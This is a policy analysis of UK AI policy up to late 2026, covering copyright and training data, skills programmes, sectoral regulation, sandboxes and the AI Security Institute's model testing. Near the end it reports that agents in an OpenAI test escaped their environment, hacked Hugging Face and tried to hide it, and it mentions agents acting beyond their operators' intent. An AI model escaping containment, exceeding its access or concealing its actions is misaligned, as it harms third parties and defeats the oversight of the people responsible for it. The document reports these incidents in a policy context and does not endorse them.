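Copyright gives the creator of a work, or whoever buys the rights, control over who may copy it. It protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts or ideas, so anyone can repeat the facts in a newspaper article. But a developer who wants to train a model on the article normally has to download it, which involves making a copy.

Much of AI training is text and data mining, the computer analysis of large numbers of works. UK law allows copying for this purpose without permission if it is for non-commercial research. A separate exception covers some temporary copies, under strict conditions. A company training a commercial model in Britain therefore usually needs a licence from the owner of each work, and a large model may be trained on billions of works.

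But copyright law applies where the copying takes place, and the largest AI companies told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. A finished model might not contain copies of the works it was trained on. During training, each work slightly changes the model's internal numbers, and Google describes the result as "learned relationships" rather than a database. However, models can memorise works that appear repeatedly in their training data. A Munich court found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics.

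In Britain's main test case, the picture library Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained abroad. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that a model could in principle be an illegal copy even if its developer trained it in another country. But it found no evidence that Stable Diffusion contained any of the works, so Getty lost that part of the case. DLA Piper (2026) noted that Getty had dropped many of the most interesting claims at trial. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to overturn the result. If Getty wins, foreign developers might need licences to offer some models in Britain, which would help creators more than any change to Britain's rules on training.

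### The EU's opt-out and other countries' rules

The EU, which Clifford used as his benchmark, has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, one for scientific research and one for anyone, including companies. Under the second, a company can copy works it has lawful access to unless the owner has opted out. Owners of online works must opt out in a form that software can read, such as an instruction on a website for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to skip it.

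European courts are still working out how far the exceptions reach. An exception for training doesn't necessarily protect a company whose model reproduces protected work, such as a news article, in its answers. Law360 reported in *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini assistant.

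The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the approaches of several countries. Britain is one of the stricter ones:

| Place | Copying works to train a commercial model |
|---|---|
| UK | Usually needs a licence |
| EU | Allowed with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out |
| Japan | Allowed if the aim is not to enjoy the work itself and the use doesn't unreasonably harm the owner |
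| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access |
| United States | Disputed; developers rely on a "fair use" defence, and creators have started more than 70 cases |
| India | Proposed compulsory licence, which developers would have to pay for |
| Australia | No exception; the government ruled one out in October 2025 |

### Four options and 11,500 replies

The government launched its consultation on 17 December 2024, four weeks before it published the Plan. It set out four options:

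- **Option 0:** leave the law alone.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- **Option 2:** allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out.
- **Option 3:** allow it for any purpose unless the owner opts out, and make developers more open about what they use.

Ministers preferred option 3, which was close to the EU's rules and so to what Clifford wanted. They received about 11,500 replies, most of them through an online survey. DSIT and DCMS's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 88% of those who used the survey chose option 1 and 7% chose option 0. Only 3%, or about 300 people and organisations, supported option 3, and 0.5% chose option 2. The government had promised that people would read every reply without help from AI, and about eighty officials did so.

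Anyone could reply to the consultation, creators had more reason to, and over 3,000 replies used template letters, so these percentages do not measure public opinion. Most technology firms preferred option 2 or 3. Still, the consultation showed that the government's compromise had little support, even among the people it was supposed to help.

### The arguments of creators and developers

Creators objected most to having to compete with AI models trained on their own work. A model trained on thousands of illustrations can produce new ones cheaply, and under option 3 an illustrator who had not opted out would not be paid. Creators also argued that the existing law works, since picture libraries, publishers and record companies already sell licences for AI training. The Society of Authors said the proposals themselves were hurting this market by creating uncertainty. A developer has little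 reason to buy a licence if the government may soon make the same copying free.

Creators also thought an opt-out would be impractical. A photographer can put an opt-out on her own website, but the same picture may appear on a client's site, a news page and a fan's blog. The government accepted that current tools don't meet every owner's needs and that some crawlers don't comply with them. Nobody can easily check whether an opt-out worked unless developers disclose what they trained on, which is why creators asked for disclosure so often.

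Developers replied that exceptions would support research and new products. Some in the AI and research sectors also criticised option 3, because it would leave Britain stricter than some competitors and companies might still train their models elsewhere.

The dispute depends heavily on whether copyright law affects where companies train models. It probably has some effect, but the government's report also lists computing power, energy costs and support for start-ups as factors. Copyright reform would not lower the high price of British electricity, so it alone would be unlikely to bring the largest training projects to the country. Keeping strict rules likewise does little to make American companies pay British authors for training done in the United States.

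Smaller British companies are the most affected. Many take an existing model and train it further on specialist data, for example to answer legal questions, and they can't easily move that work abroad. This is the best practical argument for an exception. But specialist datasets are also easier to license than the whole web, because they are smaller and have fewer owners. Several people in the consultation proposed a narrower exception, such as one for research, which might help more than option 3 and provoke less opposition.

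Requiring a licence gives creators the right to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee them an income. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers among others, acknowledged that individuals struggle to get the attention of large AI firms and that few deals benefit them. Any payments they do receive are likely to be tiny.

### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

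Parliament was considering a data bill while the consultation was open, and copyright became one of the bill's main controversies. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the rules on AI training unchanged but set deadlines for the government to produce a progress statement, an economic assessment of the four options, and a report with proposals on transparency, licensing, technical tools and enforcement. The assessment and the report were due by 18 March 2026. The Act also provides the powers for the Smart Data schemes.

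The progress statement that DSIT and DCMS published on 15 December 2025 described meetings but no decisions. Ministers had held three roundtables, and officials had set up four expert groups with more than 50 members in total. Each group had met once, in late November or early December, nine months after the consultation closed.

The government published the report and the assessment on the last possible day. In the report it dropped its preference for option 3 without choosing another. It said that it would not change the law until it was confident that reform would help both the economy and creators, and that it would gather more evidence first. It would also work with industry on good practice in disclosing training data, and would not intervene in the licensing market for now.

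The UK government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits. The government admitted that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI in Britain. It did not know how much investment copyright reform would attract, or how an exception would affect the market for licences.

Dropping option 3 was reasonable, since neither side much wanted it and the evidence was weak. But the government had preferred that option for 15 months, and its main reason for backing away was a lack of evidence, which it could have started collecting earlier. The delay also leaves creators unable to see who is using their work, although they keep their legal rights, and leaves small developers unsure which rules they will face.

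### The position in late 2026

By December 2026, the government had not said what reform, if any, it would pursue. Some of the smaller promises it made in March also seem to have slipped. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture and media committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asks when the government will open its consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), which it had planned for the summer. She also asks about a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, which was due to report in the autumn, and a review of how creators can control their work online.

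Dinenage first asked which minister is responsible for AI and copyright. DSIT had shared the subject with DCMS. AI strategy is now in the Cabinet Office and the creative industries are in DCMS, so the dispute between developers and creators spans two departments. Dinenage asked for a reply by 30 October.

Pressure from creators has continued. In *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview published by ALCS, a society that collects payments for writers, Dinenage said she was struck by the depth and breadth of creators' concerns, which went well beyond star critics such as Elton John and Paul McCartney. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, calls for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and had passed 10,000 signatures by the autumn. The government responded in August that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of the review,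 so for now it is relying on developers to volunteer the information.

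## AI skills, training and recruitment from abroad

Nine of Clifford's recommendations, numbers 14 to 22, are about people. He wanted Britain to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030 and to employ a larger share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers. Only number 19, on lifelong learning, is mainly about the rest of the workforce. By contrast, the government's best-known skills programme, AI Skills Boost, offers short online courses to every adult in the UK, and ministers want it to reach 10 million workers by 2030.

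### Measuring the skills gap

Clifford asked the government to measure the shortage of AI skills first, because the size of the other programmes should depend on the result. The last official survey dated from 2020, and he wanted "a concrete and up-to-date number". The government gave the job to Skills England, its new skills agency, and set a deadline of spring 2025.

Skills England published a report on AI skills that year, based on desk research and expert views. According to the UK government, it came with three tools for employers and training providers, including a checklist for firms adopting AI. In January 2026, DSIT published a successor to the survey Clifford wanted to replace, Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2026). DSIT had commissioned it from the consultancy in December 2024, a month before the Plan came out.

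Almost all the organisations that replied (97%) saw at least one skills gap in the AI labour market. More than half (57%) reported a gap in technical skills, and 28% said shortages of technical skills had affected their ability to meet business goals. About a third were struggling to fill AI jobs, especially senior ones. The most common complaints about candidates were too little work experience and weak technical skills.

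These percentages come from a survey that Gardiner & Theobald sent to 3,940 organisations, of which only 119 (3%) replied. Half the replies came from London. Firms with hiring problems had more reason to answer, which would exaggerate the gap. The consultancy also reported that the share of firms seeing a gap in understanding AI concepts and algorithms had risen from 55% to 60% since 2020, but with about 120 firms in each survey, a difference of up to 12 or 13 percentage points could easily be chance.

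A larger study by the research company Ipsos appeared on the same day. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bellamy, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) forecast that 3.9 million people, about 12% of the workforce, will have jobs involving core AI activities by 2035. About 5.8 million more would work alongside AI in some way. Most of them would be people in existing occupations who take on new tasks, so the forecast measures how far AI will spread rather than how many specialists the country lacks.

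The Ipsos research that DSIT published in January 2026 was already old. Ipsos had analysed job advertisements from 2021 to 2023 and surveyed the public in February and March 2024. When ministers launched AI Skills Boost, they cited "research published today" showing that only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work. That figure was nearly two years old, and hundreds of new AI products had come out since the survey.

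The government therefore still didn't have the figure Clifford had asked for. It had good reason to believe that firms were short of AI skills, but couldn't say whether Britain needed another 10,000 specialists or another 100,000.

### One million courses

The UK government reported in January 2026 that it had worked with industry to deliver "over 1 million free AI courses to workers" since June 2025, towards its target of 10 million workers. The exact figure was 1,001,147. According to DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), this is the number of AI course completions reported to the department by eleven companies: Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS.

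The count covers every AI course the companies delivered, from basic introductions to advanced training for machine learning engineers. It includes the companies' customers, website users and own employees. DSIT also included courses from One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive. DSIT would not publish a breakdown by company or course because the companies consider that information commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the million was serious training.

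The total counts completed courses rather than trained workers, so one worker who finishes five courses adds five to it. If everyone took just one course, the programme had reached 10% of its target by January. If the average was three, it had reached about 334,000 people, or 3% of the target. Some of those people may not have been workers, since the offer is open to every adult.

The difference between course completions and people trained affects whether the target is realistic. The companies recorded about 130,000 completions a month between June 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, the total would be a little under 9 million by the end of 2030. That would nearly meet the target if each completion were by a different person, but if each person took two courses, it would mean fewer than 4.5 million people. DSIT's explanation also includes no rule for when a worker counts as trained, so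 ministers could later choose a generous or a strict definition.

It is also unclear how much of the training happened because of the programme. Large technology companies already ran courses on their products. In the UK government's press release for the January launch, *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, Microsoft's UK chief executive said the company had trained more than 1.5 million people in Britain in AI. That is about 50% more than all 11 companies' completions combined, so Microsoft must have used a longer period or a looser definition. Many people would have taken these courses without a national target.

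### What the courses teach

The million completions came before the government launched the main part of the programme, a selection of courses on its AI Skills Hub website, on 28 January 2026. PwC designed the website with Innovate UK, the state innovation agency, and is the programme's delivery partner (PwC UK, 2026). Skills England checked the selected courses against a new benchmark for basic AI skills at work, as its chair explained in *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026). People who complete the courses get a virtual badge.

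The free AI training courses range from less than 20 minutes to about nine hours, according to *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* (McCann, 2026). They cover tasks such as writing prompts, drafting text and routine administration, as well as the responsible use of AI. The courses are too short to train AI professionals, and the government doesn't claim that they do.

The hub does address a real problem, because half the employers in the Ipsos research did not know which AI training was relevant to them. A single website with a checked list makes it easier to find out. The hub also resembles something Clifford suggested in recommendation 19, where he cited Singapore's national online platform for AI skills, which has courses from several providers.

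Bellamy and colleagues concluded that employers were already concentrating too much on how to use AI and too little on how to understand it, meaning skills such as judging whether an answer is accurate, keeping information private and recognising risks. Firms have less reason to pay for training in these skills because it is just as useful to a worker's next employer, so public money would do the most good there. Most of the companies that make the courses sell AI products or services, so they have an interest in teaching people to use more of them. The benchmark is the main safeguard against courses that amount to product demonstrations.

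### What the training might be worth

DSIT estimated that training 10 million workers would add over £7.5 billion a year to the economy. The calculation has three parts. The average worker produces about £77,000 of output a year, the programme would reach 10 million of them, and DSIT assumed that each would produce 1% more:

£77,000 × 10,000,000 × 0.01 = £7.7 billion.

The result depends heavily on the 1% assumption, which DSIT did not base on any measurement. DSIT called it cautious and cited International Monetary Fund research that found people with AI skills in the UK earn 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation. But employers may be paying that premium for years of experience. On DSIT's assumption, a worker who takes a 20-minute course would produce £770 more every year. A few probably will, if the course leads them to a tool they then use daily. DSIT acknowledged that the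 estimate was "highly uncertain" and said it would monitor the programme to measure the returns better.

Business groups have supported the programme but asked for more. The CBI, which represents large employers and later became one of the programme's partners, welcomed the original target of 7.5 million workers but wrote that closing the gap would need "more than policy intent". In September 2026, *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) described a report calling for a tax credit for employers who train staff in AI. A credit would help with the problem Ipsos identified, since it would repay part of the cost to a firm whose trained workers leave. It would also subsidise training that firms were going to provide anyway.

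The programme kept growing after January. The NHS, the Local Government Association and several business groups had joined by the time ministers raised the target to 10 million people, including at least 2 million employees of small and medium-sized firms. A new phase followed at London Tech Week in June, with ICAEW (2026), the chartered accountants' professional body, among the partners. On 1 December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) still presented AI Skills Boost as part of the government's work on AI adoption but gave no updated total.

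### Degrees, scholarships and apprenticeships

The schemes for specialists are much smaller. Most belong to TechFirst, a £187 million programme that covers secondary schools, universities and local employers.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TechFirst in schools | Secondary pupils | 1 million by 2028, including 400,000 in disadvantaged schools |
| TechGrad | UK undergraduates, with work placements | Up to 350 in the first year, then up to 900 a year |
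| Spärck AI scholarships | Master's students at nine universities | "Up to 100" or "hundreds" |
| TechLocal | Local employers, universities and training providers | £27 million over four years; up to 1,000 jobs |
| AI and Automation Practitioner apprenticeship | Mostly existing employees | 500 starts between February and April 2026 |
| Turing AI Fellowships | Established researchers | 40 requested; no number promised |

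The Spärck scholarships, named after the British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, are the government's response to recommendation 18. Clifford had proposed a scheme as prestigious as the Rhodes scholarships, with 100 students from Britain and abroad in the first group. The scholarships cover tuition and living costs and include mentoring and a work placement. The government offered up to 100 places in its press release of 28 January, but wrote of "hundreds" of students in its progress report a day later. The figures could both be correct if the larger one covers several years.

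On the lower figure, the government still matched Clifford's request, and TechGrad goes well beyond it. But "launched" in the progress report meant students could apply. The first scholars were due to begin in autumn 2026, and all the published numbers are maximums the government set before anyone had enrolled. A scholarship also adds a specialist only if the student would otherwise have studied something else or gone abroad. Very able students have other ways to pay for a master's degree, so they would often have studied the same subject in the UK anyway.

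Recommendation 17 was to open routes into AI other than university. An apprenticeship for AI and Automation Practitioners became available in December 2025 at Level 4, roughly equal to the first year of a bachelor's degree. UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026), an answer to a question from Ben Spencer, reports that fewer than five people started it by the end of January and 500 in the next three months. Of those 500, 86% had already worked for the same employer for over a year, so for now the scheme mainly retrains existing staff. Clifford included employer-led training among the routes he wanted, but it does less for people trying to get a first job.

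If the apprenticeship kept up that pace, it would have 2,000 starts a year. With 900 TechGrad students and 100 Spärck scholars, the total would be about 3,000 a year, or 12,000 over four years. Clifford wanted tens of thousands of additional professionals by 2030, and many of these 12,000 would not be additional.

Ordinary university courses could make a bigger difference. According to the Plan, 46,000 people graduated from AI-related programmes in 2022, so a 10% increase would produce 4,600 more graduates every year. Under recommendation 15, the government promised to help universities develop suitable courses by autumn 2027. It has put £7.8 million of the TechLocal money into new AI degrees and graduate traineeships. Clifford cited as models courses designed with employers, such as those at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where students alternate between study and paid work. Such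 courses would suit the firms that complained of inexperienced candidates.

The UK government also reported that 200,000 people were studying AI-related subjects in higher education. This figure isn't comparable with Clifford's 46,000, because it includes students in every year of a course, and he counted only those who finished.

### Women in AI

Clifford noted under recommendation 16 that women held only 22% of jobs in AI and data science, and that equal numbers would mean thousands more workers. In the Gardiner & Theobald survey, women held 20% of AI roles, down from 24% in 2020. The sample is too small to confirm a fall, but it shows no sign of progress. Ipsos found that 16% of women and 26% of men were comfortable using AI at work.

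The government promised two things by autumn 2026: a plan for improving the gender balance in digital education and jobs, and ideas for extending after-school activities for girls to cover AI. The TechFirst programme could help with the after-school activities. In October the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened it to all secondary schools, with workshops, clubs, competitions and careers talks (*10,000 young people to get foot in the door*, 2026). Microsoft, IBM and other employers will also provide 10,000 work placements over three years. The department set a target for pupils in disadvantaged schools, but none of its headline targets is for girls.

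### Recruiting researchers from abroad

Clifford thought the country should bring in top researchers quickly while these slower programmes took effect. There are few such people, and he argued that the effort would pay for itself if one of them founded the next DeepMind or OpenAI. In Recommendation 20, he proposed a headhunting team as good as those of leading AI companies, with money to make individual offers and help people move.

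DSIT had promised only to consider how to set up a recruitment team, but by January 2026 it had created one, hiring recruiters from companies including X and Google DeepMind. The government cites the team's expansion of the AI Security Institute to over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as evidence of success.

The list of former employers is impressive, but it doesn't show how many people moved to Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all have offices in London, so someone could have joined the institute from one of them while already living in Britain. Clifford also wanted recruits for British companies and other laboratories. His measure of success was the country's share of the top 1,000 researchers, which the government has not reported.

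A second body, the Global Talent Taskforce, recruits across several industries. In January 2026 ministers doubled its resources and told it to focus on AI first. It was to bring in private headhunters and help people relocate and foreign companies open offices in the UK. Its "concierge" service guides recruits through the move, which matters more to a researcher with a family and several job offers than to most migrants.

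### Visas

The government only partly agreed with Recommendation 21, which concerned the High Potential Individual visa. This visa lets recent graduates of certain foreign universities come to work in Britain without a job offer. Clifford complained that the list of eligible universities left out the Indian Institutes of Technology and, since 2020, Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, although both produce some of the world's best AI graduates. He also asked ministers to look at the cost and complexity of visas in general.

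The government replied that graduates of unlisted universities could apply by other routes, such as the Skilled Worker and Global Talent visas. Those routes are available, but they don't fully replace the High Potential visa, which suits a graduate who wants to come first and then join or start a company. A Skilled Worker needs an employer to sponsor the application, and a new graduate may not have the record of achievement that a Global Talent application requires.

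| Clifford's request | What the government had done by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open a route for graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology and Carnegie Mellon | Expanded the High Potential route, without stating in its progress report whether these universities qualify |
| Strengthen existing routes | Expanded the Innovator Founder and Global Talent routes too |
| Reduce the cost of visas, particularly for start-ups | Announced refunds of visa fees for researchers and academics in fields such as AI |
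| Make visas simpler | Offered personal help to elite recruits |

So the government eventually did more than it had agreed to. The refunds will help universities and laboratories recruit from abroad, but Clifford's concern about cost was mainly for start-ups, and many of their recruits are engineers who may not count as researchers. A refund also comes after the applicant or employer has paid, so it is least useful to anyone short of cash, and it does not shorten delays.

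In the Gardiner & Theobald survey, 38% of firms recruited from outside the UK, and they named slow visa processing, high costs and security clearance as obstacles. More firms than in 2020 reported having no international hires. The progress report does not state how many AI specialists have used the expanded routes, so it is too early to credit those routes with reversing the increase in firms without international hires.

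The government has published less about recommendation 22, on Turing AI Fellowships, which pay for researchers to spend several years on AI. Clifford asked for 15 new fellowships for experts in other subjects who want to learn AI in depth, and 25 more to replace existing ones as they end. The government agreed to expand its fellowships by autumn 2026 but did not adopt his numbers. It did not mention the fellowships in its account of the year's work on talent.

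### AI's effect on jobs

Training helps most if people know which jobs are changing. In January 2026 Liz Kendall set up the AI and the Future of Work Unit in DSIT to study AI's effect on jobs and the economy and advise the rest of government on when new policies are needed. Its advisory panel includes the economists Diane Coyle and Daniel Susskind, the CBI's Naomi Weir, and Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect. The surveys DSIT released on the day the unit launched had been finished before it was set up.

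Clancy has raised a hard problem for the unit to work on, warning that if employers use AI to cut junior and graduate jobs, the country will later run short of people with higher skills. Senior engineers start as junior ones, so a firm that stops hiring beginners saves money now but has nobody to promote in ten years. It could hire people trained elsewhere, but every firm has the same incentive to leave the training to others. Employers in the Gardiner & Theobald survey already found senior posts the hardest to fill and blamed candidates' lack of experience, which more online courses won't provide.

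## Regulation, safety testing and assurance

Clifford wanted Britain to understand the dangers of advanced AI better and to be less cautious about using it. In recommendation 23, he asked the government to keep expanding the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models. Recommendations 25 to 28 were meant to make regulators more willing to allow new products. Recommendation 29 was to build up an industry that checks AI systems, and recommendation 30 concerned the Alan Turing Institute. By December 2026, AISI was well funded but had no legal powers, and ministers had not introduced the law on powerful models that they had promised to consult on.

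The UK government and HM Treasury have announced five main sums for this work:

| Recipient or fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| AISI, from the 2025 Spending Review | £240 million |
| AISI, additional money announced in October 2026 | £120 million |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million |
| Regulators' Pioneer Fund | £8.9 million |
| AI Capability Fund, for regulators | £3.6 million |

These sums may cover different periods, but about 94% of the total is for AISI.

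### Regulating AI where people use it

Britain has no general AI regulator. Each regulator applies the law it already enforces to AI in its own industry. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for example, regulates software that suggests a diagnosis as a medical device, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms that use AI to deal with customers. Narayan defended this approach in the Commons in May 2026, saying that many regulations already apply to AI "at the point of use", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

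The main advantage of relying on existing regulators is their expertise. A wrong diagnosis and an unfair loan are different problems, and the MHRA and the FCA each know their own field. Parliament also doesn't have to pass a new law each time the technology changes.

One general-purpose model can be used in hospitals, banks and schools, and its developer makes most of the important decisions before any of them buys it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinates the regulators. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. A council that buys a tool for choosing which benefit claims to investigate can't easily find out whether the tool learned from biased data, but may be held responsible for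 the results.

Changes in government have probably made co-ordination harder. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new Prime Minister "scattered responsibility for technology policy across government".

Regulators may also need stronger powers in their own industries. The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its final report on 10 September 2026, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), a statement from the patient safety investigator HSSIB. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the commission wanted hospitals to introduce new AI tools in stages and monitor them continuously, and that it suggested stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The MHRA is one of the best-equipped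 regulators for AI, so this advice weakens the argument that existing law is enough.

### Changing regulators' incentives

Regulators have good reason to be cautious, because they get blamed for approving a dangerous product, but the people who would have benefited from a useful one may never know it was delayed. Clifford tried to change these incentives with money, guidance from ministers, supervised trials and annual reports.

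The two funds for regulators total £12.5 million. If the 19 regulators Kendall wrote to in January 2026 shared it equally, each would get about £660,000, enough to pay a few specialists for a year or two. Clifford had described some of the gaps in regulators' AI skills as urgent.

Under recommendation 26, government departments would use guidance to tell the regulators they oversee to prioritise safe AI innovation. The government agreed to this only where a department had identified a problem and the law allowed it to issue guidance. Guidance can affect what a regulator works on first, but it can't override a legal duty to protect patients or savers.

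Ministers later announced the Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws. Pinsent Masons reported that the bill would strengthen regulators' existing duty to consider economic growth "without undermining regulators' core objectives", such as safety. Safety should therefore still come first if it conflicts with growth. The stronger duty would matter most where a regulator could reasonably decide either way.

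The annual reports under recommendation 28 would let ministers and companies compare regulators. But Clifford wanted them to cover only how each regulator had enabled innovation. A regulator that rightly stopped a harmful product would have nothing to report, so regulators could get more credit for approvals than for good judgement.

### How a sandbox works

The UK government's guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (July 2026), distinguishes advisory sandboxes, which help companies follow existing rules, from those in which the government temporarily changes or suspends some of the rules.

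The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which it runs with Nvidia, seems to be advisory. Firms get better data, technical expertise and help with regulation while they are still experimenting. For example, a start-up that wants to build a program to spot fraudulent payments may not have enough realistic data to test the idea, and may not know which financial rules would apply. The sandbox can help with both before the start-up has spent much money.

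The MHRA's AI Airlock is for AI that counts as a medical device. Its second phase includes assistants that write up doctors' notes, give medical advice or suggest diagnoses. These products are hard to classify. Software that only types up a consultation is much like a dictation machine, but if an update lets it suggest a diagnosis, a mistake could harm the patient. In the Airlock, the MHRA and developers can work out what evidence such a product needs. The MHRA can then apply what it learns to similar products.

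Sandbox results are limited evidence of how a product will perform in wider use, because the companies volunteer and their staff know that a regulator is watching. A tool that works well in one keen hospital may also do worse when many busy hospitals adopt it. That is a good reason to keep monitoring a product after it leaves the sandbox, as the healthcare commission recommended.

### The AI Growth Lab

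In October 2025 DSIT proposed a sandbox for the whole economy, the AI Growth Lab, which would give companies temporary exemptions from rules that hold back AI products. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026) reported that many developers found the rules outdated or rigid in areas such as healthcare and transport. DSIT invited evidence until 2 January 2026 on which industries to start with, how long tests should last and who should supervise them.

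It also asked who should run the lab. One option was for a lead regulator to run each sandbox, with others joining if a product crossed several industries, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI Growth Lab*. The alternative was for the government to run the lab centrally. A central body could be bolder than a lead regulator, which might be as cautious as before, but it would know less about each industry and its risks.

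In the Plan, Clifford had already suggested creating a central body if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation. It would tolerate more risk, license trials exempt from an industry's usual rules, and accept liability for the results.

In the July 2026 guidance, the government described how a trial would work:

1. Someone identifies a law that is blocking a new product or service.
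2. The government legislates to create a sandbox for it.
3. Companies apply, and agree with officials on the scope of the test and the safeguards.
4. They try out the product, possibly with real customers, while officials monitor it and can stop the test.
5. Officials evaluate the results. If the product is safe and effective, ministers can propose making the change in the law permanent.

The guidance says that any legislation that acts as a "blocker to innovation and growth" could be relaxed, and it does not list any laws as off limits. In the Lords in March, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that could never be modified. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that the powers would have "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*.

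The government promised to set out responsibilities and protections before each test, but the guidance does not explain who would pay if a product injured someone, and it does not include Clifford's idea of having the state take on the liability. Ordinary law would presumably still apply. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on how English law deals with accidental harm from AI (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). An injured customer could sue for negligence, but might find it harder to show that the company fell below the proper standard if the government had suspended the rule that set it.

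In *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025), techUK welcomed the proposal on the day DSIT announced it. The July guidance does not summarise the replies to the call for evidence, so it does not show how consumer groups, unions or the regulators responded.

In July 2026 the government still had to seek the powers from Parliament through the Regulating for Growth Bill. Even after the bill becomes law, each sandbox will need further legislation under the second step above. Yet in January, less than four weeks after the call for evidence closed, Kendall had described the lab as one of several initiatives that "create safe spaces to trial AI". The Treasury's October package also included money to plan another sandbox, which would help companies and public bodies use AI agents for cyber defence.

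### Testing the most advanced models

AISI began in 2023 as the first state body in the world devoted to the safety of advanced AI. A developer gives AISI staff access to a model, often before release. The staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyber attack, and try to bypass the safeguards meant to block them. The developer can use the results to fix weaknesses before the public gets the model.

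By January 2026 AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested 30 advanced models. Its researchers had 10 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and published a study in *Science* on AI's ability to persuade people. They also wrote the Frontier AI Trends Report, a public account of how fast models are improving. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's own chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence so far from any government body.

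Developers' co-operation is better evidence of AISI's standing. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Anthropic would have had little reason to share unreleased models with AISI if it didn't find AISI's work useful.

The figure of 30 models is harder to interpret because the progress report does not state how long AISI's staff had to test each one, how many they saw before release, or how often a developer changed or delayed a model because of their findings. Those facts would show whether the tests make AI safer as well as better understood.

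The extra £120 million increases the Spending Review money by half and is for testing new systems and developing technical standards. In October, Narayan put the staff at "more than 100" technical specialists, the same figure as in January, so the new money may be important for hiring.

### The promised law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. The government was more cautious in its response to recommendation 23. It said it would consult on a law and that it "intends" to make AISI a statutory body, one created by an Act of Parliament. It gave spring 2025 as the date for both.

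Neither had happened by the end of 2026. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October (Rough, 2026), reported that the government had not introduced legislation on the most powerful models. It had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make rules about AI, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. Of the 37 bills that Osborne Clarke (2026) counted in the King's Speech that May, the most relevant to AI was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would loosen other laws. MLex's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* noted that the programme left broader questions about AI regulation unresolved. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister cited the Regulating for Growth Bill and AISI's work, according to Westminster Brief.

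Several incidents that summer made the issue more urgent. During an internal OpenAI test, AI agents escaped their testing environment and got onto the internet. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic disclosed a separate incident, according to TLT (2026). In a letter dated 4 September and published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments by companies were still enough and whether companies had to report such incidents.

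Three days later Narayan told the Commons that the most advanced AI agents could increasingly act on their own. Rough quotes the Commons record of that day, which describes agents taking "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". In October the minister announced a specialist team to respond to serious incidents involving agents. The team could limit the damage once officials know about an incident, but Narayan did not announce plans to require developers to report incidents to them.

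The OpenAI incident also shows a gap in regulating AI at the point of use. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so no bank or hospital was using them. A regulatory system built around the users of AI can do little when a model causes harm inside the company that made it.

### For and against legislating

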